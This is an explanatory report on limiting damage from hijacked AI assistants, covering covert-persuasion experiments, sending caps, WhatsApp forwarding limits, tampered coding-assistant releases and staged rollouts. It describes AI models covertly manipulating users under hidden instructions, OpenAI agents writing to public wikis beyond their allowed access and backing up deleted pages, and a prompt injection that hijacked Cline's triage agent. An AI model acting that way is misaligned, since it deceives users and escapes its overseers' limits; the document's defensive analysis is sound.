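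Persuasion can be even harder to detect. Suppose a client asks Maria which payroll service to use, she has her assistant answer, and a planted memory makes it recommend a bad one. The reply goes to the right person, answers the question and may contain no false statement. A reviewer could notice the bias only by comparing many answers or by tracing the recommendation to the planted memory. The reviewer could ask Maria to approve the reply, but she might not know enough about payroll services to object.

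A review of outgoing messages might also leave out what the agent tells its own user. Muse gave bank balances, unprompted, to the employee who was already chatting with it, so a check limited to emails and purchases would not have stopped it. An attacker who wanted Maria's own password could have the assistant ask her for it without writing to a client. To catch that request, the operator would also have to review the assistant's replies to her, which would mean checking far more text and delaying ordinary conversations.

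## Experiments on covert persuasion by chatbots

A review of an assistant's outgoing messages can catch a bad link more easily than a biased answer. Someone who controlled the assistant might leave out the link and argue for a policy, a product or a false claim instead, so it matters how much harm biased answers could do. A phishing page either gets the password or doesn't, but a biased answer may change a belief only slightly or temporarily. To measure that change, researchers have to ask people for their views before and after the conversation.

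### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the closest test of such a hijack in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

For the next eight weeks, 1,422 participants had an assistant whose system prompt told it to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Another 1,106 had the same assistant without that instruction. The remaining 632 also had the assistant without the instruction, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

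The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to bring up UBI only where it fitted, for example in a conversation about jobs or taxes, and then only once, in a sentence or two. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to many everyday questions, both of which should have made covert persuasion easier.

The researchers measured attitudes with three questions, each answered on a five-point scale. For the question about a payment of $1,500 a month, they also calculated the change in the share of people on the side the chatbot argued for.

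| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Same shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on the $1,500 payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It counts as statistically significant on the full scale because the researchers had planned to test only for movement in the direction argued, though the usual two-sided interval just touches zero. The data are consistent with a true shift of 3 points on the payment question, but not with one anywhere near 21.

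### Open persuasion against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the three experiments on UK policies, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

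In the first two experiments, AI moved people about 14 points on a 100-point agreement scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. It moved them 6.0 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters, which included practice against the AI, reduced that gap to 4.1 points. In the third experiment, AI moved people 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, while AI increased it by about 21p. This is a large difference, but people may be more generous with a £1 bonus than with their savings.

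The 14 points are a distance along a scale, while the 21 points are a change in the share of people who took a side. For a fair comparison, the 0.49 in the table is about 12% of the length of a five-point scale, which is close to Hackenburg's result. Both are well above the result in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, where a chat of about six minutes moved support for US presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100. Most voters have firmer views about candidates than about UBI, so an attacker trying to change votes should probably expect much less than 21 points, even from open argument.

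### Why both results can be true

To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue that estimates of the risk should include both steps. Most experiments guarantee that people receive the message by paying them to discuss the subject.

After five weeks of ordinary use, only a third of users had seen the covert assistant mention UBI, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's version of the platform. Even with these additions, the assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention.

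Rarity explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side by 51 percentage points. If those additional people had all moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the group's average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36). The measured shift was less than a fifth of that. So rarity roughly halved the effect. The argument also had less effect on those who heard it, which reduced the average shift by a further factor of about five.

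The covert argument was weaker partly because it was shorter. The sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A passing remark has room for one or two checkable claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion was closely correlated with the number of such claims. Their AI made about 37 per conversation. When they limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

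Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had included an opening to bring up UBI in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 overall. But these people were not a random group, so the difference may have other causes.

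An earlier trial on the same platform helps to separate the effect of hiding the motive from the effect of the topic rarely coming up. Researchers paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with an assistant. Some assistants had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and others were told to give a balanced account. The hidden instruction shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation on UBI. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that hiding the motive reduces persuasion much less once the topic comes up.

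An attacker could make the assistant raise a subject more often or argue harder, but more users would notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company would worry about losing those users, but an attacker would worry more that their complaints could lead the operator to the altered prompt.

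### Purchases

When a user asks for a recommendation, the chatbot doesn't need to raise the subject itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. They randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

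When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot was told to promote them. When the chatbot also had to hide the promotion, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% of its users reported noticing any bias. Measured from the 20% baseline, hiding the promotion halved the effect to about 21 points, which was still far more than eight weeks of covert argument achieved on UBI.

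The chatbots did much of this by describing the other books briefly or adding reservations about them. In a version with a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% of participants still chose one, which was not a statistically significant reduction.

These results suggest that planted recommendations in an assistant's memory are more worrying than covert political argument. But the books cost about $7 on average, and the participants did not pay for them. Maria would probably check other sources before choosing a payroll service.

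### Facts

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an assistant. In one experiment, the fifth was always one the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. This table shows how often it succeeded.

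| | Right on the first four questions | Wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

When students were not given the correct answers, they did not become warier of an assistant that had been wrong every time (the difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). When they were given the answers, they learned to distrust the bad assistant but also to trust the good one, which made its first false answer more convincing. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the hijacking of an assistant with a good record, although the record was only four questions long and the students were not supposed to look anything up.

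In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An older model, GPT-4o, raised belief by 12 to 14 points out of 100 when told to argue for the theory, and lowered it by about as much when told to argue against it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information cut the increase to less than 5 points.

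An attacker who can edit the system prompt could delete such an instruction, so resistance from the model's training is more useful against a hijack. When told to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 usually argued against them instead, and belief in them fell by 14 points. The other three recent models in the study complied in at least 88% of conversations.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave a Google model covert goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. The results differed by topic and country, so findings from one topic or country may not apply to another. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. An outbound review that counted such tactics could therefore be a poor guide to the harm.

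### Help with writing

An assistant that helps people write can influence them without raising a subject or making an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards. A later study, *Reactive Writers* (2026), suggests how this can happen. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from those the assistant offered.

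### What 1 point means for millions of people

If a hijacked assistant had 10 million users, the 1-point shift would gain its side 100,000 supporters, but the study's confidence interval is consistent with anything from a loss of 160,000 to a gain of 370,000.

The central estimate of 1% is a net figure, so more than 1% of users might have changed their minds. For example, 6% might have moved towards the assistant's side and 5% away from it. Averages also don't show how far each person moved. In the first of Costello's experiments, arguing for and against a theory had similar average effects, but 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against it, and only 7% did when it argued in favour.

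Another problem with using the figure to predict a vote is that the assistant in the experiment always argued against the user's own view. A hijacker who wanted UBI to win would argue for it with everyone, and would gain no votes from people who already supported it. If half of the 10 million users already supported UBI, and the effect on the rest was still 1 point, the gain would be 50,000 votes. If the assistant's users made up a fifth of all voters, that would be 0.1% of the electorate, enough to change only a very close result.

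The effect may also fade before the vote. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. In the social media trial, the shift fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks. About nine weeks after the hidden instruction ended, it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey on UBI but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

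The weekly surveys showed no clear build-up in persuasion over the eight weeks, so a hijacker might not be able to make up for the fading by repeating the message. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

Opposing messages can also undo the effect. In Costello's first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. That correction came immediately and addressed each claim. The operator of a hijacked assistant could use its conversation records to make similar corrections, but only after discovering the hijack. Until then, rival campaigns may be arguing the opposite position.

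Covert persuasion on this scale would also leave a lot of evidence. The experimental assistant mentioned UBI about 2.2 times per user over eight weeks, which would amount to 22 million conversations for 10 million users. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could regularly ask an assistant the same questions and look for changes in its answers. In the Indiana experiment, by contrast, most of the successful logins came within 12 hours, so a day-long hijack threatens people's passwords much more than their opinions.

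### Assistants that people have used for years

Nobody has tested a compromised assistant that people have relied on for years. Velez's participants had used their assistant for about four weeks before the hidden instruction began, and they knew the study might expose them to persuasive information. The effect was larger among those who trusted the platform (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

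Long use might not make people easier to persuade. Across Costello's four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but frequent users changed theirs less. Over years with the same assistant, people could come to trust it more but also learn where it tends to go wrong. The assistant would also have much more information about each person and could tailor its arguments accordingly.

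Velez's experiment changed only the hidden instruction. An attacker who could retrain the model or control the sources it searched might have more influence.

There is little evidence on decisions that could cost people a lot of money, partly because researchers can't ethically trick people into losing their savings. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with assistants, some of which had hidden incentives, but the decisions were hypothetical. An assistant that can make purchases may not need to persuade anyone. A user might tell it to sign up for a good payroll service and never see the alternatives.

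## WhatsApp's forwarding caps and other limits on sending

A limit on how much an account can send works equally well against a phishing link and a persuasive falsehood, because it doesn't depend on the content of the messages. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, had little choice but to use this kind of limit because its messages are end-to-end encrypted. Only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt them, so the company can't check their content on its servers.

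### From 256 chats to one

Early versions of WhatsApp let a user forward a message to up to 256 chats at once. In July 2018, after false rumours on the app had contributed to mob killings in India, WhatsApp began testing a limit of five chats there and 20 elsewhere. It extended the five-chat limit worldwide in January 2019. At that time, a chat could be with one person or a group of up to 256 members.

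In April 2020 WhatsApp added a stricter rule for messages that had been forwarded repeatedly. Each forwarded message carries a count of how many times it has been forwarded. When the count reaches five, the app labels the message as forwarded many times and lets users forward it to only one chat at a time. In 2022 WhatsApp also stopped people from forwarding an already forwarded message to more than one group at once.

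WhatsApp's forward count measures the length of a forwarding chain, not the number of copies. If someone sends a message to a thousand people and each forwards it once, every forwarded copy has a count of one. Copying the text into a new message resets the count to zero, so a hijacked assistant that writes its own messages would never reach the limit.

WhatsApp said that the limit of five reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide and the 2020 rule reduced highly forwarded messages by 70%. These are the company's own before-and-after comparisons, and the second covers the first weeks of the pandemic, when messaging habits were changing anyway. Some of the 70% drop may also come from people copying and pasting messages instead of forwarding them. Neither figure measures how many people a false message reached.

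### A simulation of the caps

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) tested the earlier caps on a model of real groups. The researchers joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia through open invitation links and collected posts from 60 days before each country's election to 15 days after it. The data covered 6,470 groups and about 389,000 users. Two groups were treated as connected if they shared a member, because that person could carry a message from one to the other.

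The simulation ran in rounds.

1. One randomly chosen user posts a message to their groups, up to the cap.
2. Everyone in those groups has now seen the message.
3. Each person who has seen it has a fixed chance of becoming a sharer, who posts it to their own groups, again up to the cap.
4. The process repeats until everyone has shared the message or it stops spreading.

Melo and colleagues compared forwarding caps of 5, 20 and 256 groups and found that lower caps slowed a message but did not keep it from reaching the whole connected network. They give the delay as tenfold in their results and up to a hundredfold in their conclusion, where they compare a cap of five with the original 256.

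The caps fail to prevent spread partly because people in the model never lose interest, so everyone eventually shares the message, even when the chance of sharing is only one in 1,000. A more realistic version gave the message a limited lifetime. Under the cap of five, a message that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds reached nearly all of them. The researchers did not repeat this test with the higher caps, so we can't tell how much the cap of five reduced the message's reach.

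A delay helps if the message becomes outdated or somebody acts in the meantime. About 80% of the images in the data circulated for no more than two days. Melo and colleagues suggest using the delay to spot a harmful item early and turn off forwarding for that item alone.

The time available to stop a message varies greatly. In an estimate that used the real intervals between posts, still with a cap of five, 60% of users in India saw the message within 200 minutes. In Brazil, the message took about two days to reach half of the users in the faster of two estimates based on real data. India's groups had more automated, spam-like posting, so they are probably the better guide to how fast a hijacked assistant could spread a message.

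The model's cap is also stricter than WhatsApp's, because it limits how many groups a person can ever send the message to, while WhatsApp limits each act of forwarding. Few people would bother to forward the same message 50 times, but software could do it automatically.

### Why five may be too many

A cap lowers the reproduction number, which here means the average number of new sharers each sharer produces. Suppose every group has 256 members, no two groups overlap, and one in 500 people who see a message shares it. The sharing rate is invented, but the group size is not.

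| Groups per sharer | People reached | New sharers |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65,280 | 131 |
| 20 | 5,100 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,275 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 255 | 0.5 |

Only the cap of one group brings the number below 1, which means the message dies out. The top rows exaggerate the problem because few people belong to even 20 groups, let alone 256. But a message half as persuasive would still spread under the cap of five, and one twice as persuasive would spread slightly even under the cap of one.

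### How a token bucket works

Most assistants send new messages instead of forwarding old ones, so their operators need a limit on sending. A common method is the token bucket, which allows short bursts of activity but restricts the average rate. Suppose the operator of Maria's assistant gives her a bucket that holds 20 tokens.

1. The bucket starts full. Each email costs one token.
2. The software adds a token every three minutes but never lets the bucket hold more than 20.
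3. If the bucket is empty, the next email waits for a new token.

At 9:00 a stranger's message hijacks the assistant, which tries to email all 400 clients.

| Time | Emails sent so far | Emails waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 20 | 380 |
| 9:03 | 21 | 379 |
| 10:00 | 40 | 360 |
| 12:00 | 80 | 320 |
| 4:00 the next morning | 400 | 0 |

If a client phones Maria at 10:00 and she pauses the assistant, the malicious email reaches 40 people instead of 400, but if nobody notices the attack, all 400 still get it.

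In any period, this bucket can release at most 20 emails plus 20 for each hour, or 500 in a day. A simple cap of 500 a day would allow the same total, but all 400 emails could go out at 9:00. If that cap reset at midnight, an attacker could also send 500 emails just before midnight and 500 just after.

The bucket would also delay Maria's spring newsletter until 4:00 the next morning. As with an outbound review, the operator could let her approve a larger mailing.

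### What to count

Google's published limits allow 500 emails a day from a personal Gmail account. A paid Workspace account can send 2,000 a day, to no more than 3,000 different recipients. The hijacked mailing to Maria's clients fits within all of these limits. Limits this high are meant to stop bulk spammers without hindering ordinary businesses, but 400 emails from a small business to people who trust it can do a lot of harm.

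An operator could set lower limits or count something other than messages.

| What the cap counts | Effect on the mailing to Maria's clients | How an attacker could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | Slows it | Send slowly or use more accounts |
| New recipients | None, because Maria has written to all of them before | Write to existing contacts |
| Messages with the same text | Stops it after the first few | Have the assistant reword each one |
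| Messages with the same link | Stops it even if the wording varies | Use many links, or none |

A cap on new recipients is most useful against a spammer who has bought a list of addresses. For assistants, a cap on repeated links is more promising, because an assistant can reword a message with almost no effort, while the attacker has to prepare each additional link. A false claim can spread without a link, so the operator would also need to cap total messages.

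None of these caps covers what the assistant tells Maria in their own conversation. She might ask it 50 questions in a morning, so a limit on answers low enough to stop a hijacker would make the assistant useless to her.

### Millions of accounts below the limit

Limits on individual accounts work badly when an attacker controls the assistant that all of them share. Suppose 10 million accounts may each send 20 messages a day. An attacker who edits the shared system prompt could have every account send its full allowance:

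10,000,000 accounts × 20 messages = 200 million messages a day

Every account stays within its limit, so none triggers an alert. Lowering the limit to one message a day would make the assistant nearly useless for email and still let through 10 million messages.

The operator can see the attack only by adding up activity across accounts. For example, once a link has appeared in more than 10,000 messages within an hour, the operator could hold it until a person has checked it. If the attacker used a single link, the limit would cut 200 million messages to about 10,000.

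The software has to update that count almost immediately. Spread evenly over a day, 200 million messages is about 2,300 a second, so the attack would pass 10,000 messages in a little over four seconds. If the software updated the count only every ten minutes, nearly 1.4 million messages could go out between updates. Like an outbound review, the limit has to run on a system that the attacker can't change.

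Links are easy to count because copies match exactly. To match images, Melo and colleagues used a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays the same when an image changes only slightly. They tracked images because people usually pass them on unaltered, whereas text is harder to track, especially if an assistant rewords it.

Encryption makes it difficult for a messaging company to keep such totals, but two papers propose partial solutions. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020) found that false stories were still widely shared in public groups after fact-checkers had debunked them, and proposed a way for WhatsApp to flag such content while keeping its encryption. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024) proposes that users send doubtful messages to a chatbot themselves, which lets them decide what to disclose. Both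 proposals depend on someone having already checked the claim or being able to check it quickly. An assistant's operator can count messages more easily, because the assistant writes them on the operator's own system, before they are encrypted.

### The cost in emergencies

In a flood, 100,000 people might ask their assistants to send relatives the same link to a list of shelters. This would look like an attack to software that only counts messages. Under the limit above, the first 10,000 messages would go out and the other 90,000 would wait for a reviewer. A ten-minute delay, which hardly matters for a newsletter, could be dangerous for someone deciding which road to take. Twitter's 2020 halt on verified accounts caused a similar problem by keeping a weather office from posting its own tornado warnings.

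The operator could exempt links to official emergency sites in advance. This is safer than exempting the accounts of emergency services, because anyone who hijacked such an account could use the exemption to send anything. But exempting links fails if someone takes over the official site, and it leaves out the volunteer group or local shop whose page turns out to be the most useful.

An attacker could also use a limit to suppress a genuine warning, by sending thousands of copies from fake accounts until the software held back everyone else's copies too. Counting only messages from established accounts toward the limit would make this harder. Slowing the spread of a suspicious link instead of stopping it would also help, but it would let more of a real attack through.

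Melo and colleagues recommend temporarily restricting suspect users and content, especially during elections. This would probably do the most good then, but a mistake would also do the most harm, because people have urgent and legitimate reasons to share the same content.

### The flooding of a German wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents from OpenAI flooded a small website, although no one had hijacked them. The site, DseWiki, is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers that anyone could edit, and it had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents were working on timed research tasks and used the wiki to leave one another answers. OpenAI had meant to let them read the internet but not write to it.

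Reported volumes differ mainly because they count different things. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, the figure of about 18,000 posts covers six wikis, while that of more than 15,000 covers DseWiki alone. The published data contain 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki.

The daily average depends even more on the period than on the total. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) gives 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months, or roughly 170 to 200 a day. But Von Arx and colleagues' timeline runs only from 11 May to 2 July, which puts the average for all six wikis at about 340 a day. Most of the activity fell within a single week. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the seven days from 16 June, or nearly 1,900 a day, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026).

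Even that peak is only about 1.3 edits a minute, so a limit of ten a minute, which sounds strict but would allow 14,400 a day, might never have been reached. A sitewide limit of 100 edits a day would have taken effect within about 80 minutes on an average day that week, and the wiki's regular users would probably never have noticed it.

*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents used 3,700 different names over six weeks, averaging about five posts per name. A limit on each user would therefore have done very little. Every name looked harmless by itself, so the wiki faced the same problem as an operator with 10 million accounts.

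A moderator noticed the edits and began cleaning up on 2 June, two weeks before the surge. At the peak, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. The agents noticed the deletions and made backup copies. In total they created about 4,600 pages, compared with the 2,640 that people had written since 2001. A limit of 100 new pages a day would have let the moderator keep up, and the rate at which a moderator can delete pages is a sensible basis for setting the limit.

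OpenAI was in a much better position to stop the edits, because it ran the agents and could switch them off. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the edits stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI intervened. If they are right, the company acted quickly once it looked at the wiki, but that was four weeks after the agents' first successful edit there. Counting how often all its agents contacted each website might have alerted OpenAI to the activity on this nearly abandoned wiki much earlier.

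The public learned of the incident on 4 September. Reuters reported in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had used wikis as message boards, and said such incidents needed more transparency. The company described the incident as misalignment, an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, and promised a framework for reporting such cases. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when.

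The wiki's owner, Helmut Leitner, responded on 4 September by requiring a password for every edit. This is a much stronger barrier than a rate limit, and it ended 25 years of open editing. The loss is small for a site with two edits a year, but a busy wiki that did the same could lose many of its new contributors.

Limits set by individual websites would also miss activity that agents spread thinly. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers later found similar activity on 12 more websites. If agents had made only 30 edits on one of them over two months, no reasonable limit would have stopped them, and the site's owner would have had to recognise the edits from their content. OpenAI could have counted those edits together with the thousands its agents were making elsewhere.

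## Tampered coding assistants and limits on how far a failure spreads

An assistant's limits on sending are part of its software, so an attacker who alters that software before users install it may be able to remove those limits. Attackers altered releases of two coding assistants, Amazon Q Developer in July 2025 and Cline in February 2026. Both assistants can run commands on a programmer's computer. Neither attack did much damage, but both used the official update channel, which users have good reason to trust.

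### Amazon Q Developer

The attacker added code to the public source code repository for Amazon Q's extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The code would have started the assistant with approval requests turned off and instructed it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first public report, says the attacker wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater".

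According to AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud company, an automated build system ran code proposed by outsiders, which let the attacker extract the system's access token for the repository. AWS admits in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the token had broader permissions than it should have had. The token allowed the attacker to change the source code, and Amazon's release process then automatically included the change.

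The times below come from Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*.

| Time in July 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:30 | The attacker finishes adding the code |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0, which contains it |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Developers remove the code from the repository |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases a clean version, 1.85.0 |
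| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its report |

The altered version was the latest one for about 31 hours. Nobody caught the code in the four days before release, perhaps because it entered only the final public version, not the test versions. Three people reviewed the code's removal. Zenity Labs found that this was unusual for the project, so Amazon probably knew by then that something was wrong. AWS did not publish its notice until five days later, on the evening after the news report.

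AWS has not said how many people installed version 1.84.0. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* gives a figure of nearly one million, but this counts installations of the extension overall, so it is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

The malicious code reached users' computers but did not run, because of what AWS called a syntax error. The hacker said the code was defective on purpose, as a warning, according to SC Media. Both accounts could be true. In either case, users were safe because the attacker made a mistake or chose to disable the code, and a competent attacker with worse intentions would have had the same access.

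AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (January 2026) disclosed a similar weakness in four of Amazon's other repositories, where faulty filters could have given an outsider administrative permissions.

### Cline

The Cline attack probably began with a prompt injection. In December 2025 Cline's developers set up an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* that instructions in a report could make the agent run commands, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials used to publish Cline.

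Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February, after several follow-up messages got no useful reply. Cline removed the agent the same day and tried to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong token. On 10 February Khan passed on an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still worked. Cline answered that it had replaced them all.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) reports that the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, the agent that the AgentWorm researchers attacked. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the altered one as withdrawn seven minutes later. The attack did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors, which had far more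 users.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the altered version. That is close to normal traffic, since *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, an average of about 4,700 every eight hours. The number of people affected was probably lower than the number of downloads, because automated systems often download the same program repeatedly. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (The Hacker News, 2026).

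Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after publication, but Cline took nearly eight more hours to withdraw it. If downloads came at a steady rate, withdrawing it at 3:40 a.m. would have limited them to about 120.

Unlike the code in Amazon Q, the added script worked. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, and researchers disagree about how dangerous installing it this way was. Likhith warns that OpenClaw's background service could give an attacker lasting access to the computer. Plate found that the script didn't start that service, and compares the attack to a prank. Plate's assessment fits the evidence better, though the attacker could just as easily have installed malware.

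Attackers attempted something closer to that in October 2026, when a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. It collected information about the user's computer and tried to give the attackers access to it. Cursor's *Security notice* says at most 5,000 users were affected. The updated Japanese version, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, says the extension was available for about 11 hours.

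### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

An accident shows how much faster a bad release can spread. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update to the rules its software uses to recognise attacks. The rules referred to 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. Earlier tests had accepted any value for the last piece of data, so the software had never tried to read it.

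CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million computers, or about 109,000 a minute. The altered version of Cline averaged about eight downloads a minute. Most of the difference comes from how the updates were delivered. CrowdStrike sent its update to every eligible computer that was online, whereas people got Cline's new version when they or their systems next installed it.

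Withdrawing the update prevented further crashes but did not repair computers that had already crashed. Customers initially had to fix those by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of them to come back online.

An assistant that runs on its operator's servers can change even faster, because users have nothing to install. The operator can restore the original system prompt just as quickly, but can't recall messages the assistant has already sent.

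### Releasing in stages

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, first to its own employees, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. It did not do this for rule updates, which it wanted to deliver quickly enough to counter new attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that after the outage, the company began releasing rule updates in stages too, with time to observe each stage before the next. Customers also gained more control over when they received updates.

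This is how a four-day release might work for an assistant with 10 million installations.

| Day | Share with the new version | Installations exposed | Installations still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 | 9.9 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million | 9 million |
| 3 | 50% | 5 million | 5 million |
| 4 | 100% | 10 million | 0 |

If the operator finds a serious fault on the first day, only the 100,000 installations in the first stage are exposed, instead of 10 million. A smaller first stage would expose fewer but might miss the fault. Suppose a fault causes a visible problem on one installation in 10,000 each day. The operator can expect about ten problems on the first day among 100,000 installations, but has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one among 1,000.

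A delayed payload can defeat this method. If the altered version behaves normally for a week, it passes every stage, and the harmful behavior then starts on all 10 million installations at once. Staged release is also less useful when the harm falls on people other than the user. An assistant that quietly sends bad links to its user's contacts may cause no crashes and give the user no reason to complain.

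Checking where a release came from can catch a delayed payload, because the check doesn't depend on what the program does. StepSecurity flagged the Cline release because someone had published it by hand and it lacked the usual signed record of how it was built. That check would not have caught the Amazon Q release, which Amazon built with its own system from its own repository. To prevent that release, Amazon needed to stop an outsider from adding code without another developer's approval.

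Users can also protect themselves by waiting to install new versions. StepSecurity sells a tool that blocks new versions for two days by default, reasoning that researchers detect most such attacks within 24 hours. A two-day wait would have avoided both altered releases, since clean versions appeared after about 31 and eight hours. If everyone waited, fewer early users would notice problems, but this matters less when automated scanners find them first, as StepSecurity's did with Cline.

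### Separate, narrow and short-lived permissions

Staged release works only if an attacker can't skip the stages. Cline required a maintainer's approval for its normal production releases, but anyone with the stolen token could publish a new version directly. The person who prepares a release should therefore not hold credentials that allow them to send it to everyone.

Cline used separate credentials for production and for its nightly versions, which are experimental builds for people willing to test them. But the online stores that distribute Cline gave both sets the same power, so anyone who stole the nightly credentials could publish to all users. Khan recommended publishing nightly versions under a different package name and identity, with credentials that work only there.

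Narrow permissions would have helped Amazon more. The attacker could extract the build system's token, but could not have used it to add code if it had lacked permission to write to the repository. AWS now advises customers to remove write permissions from such tokens unless absolutely necessary.

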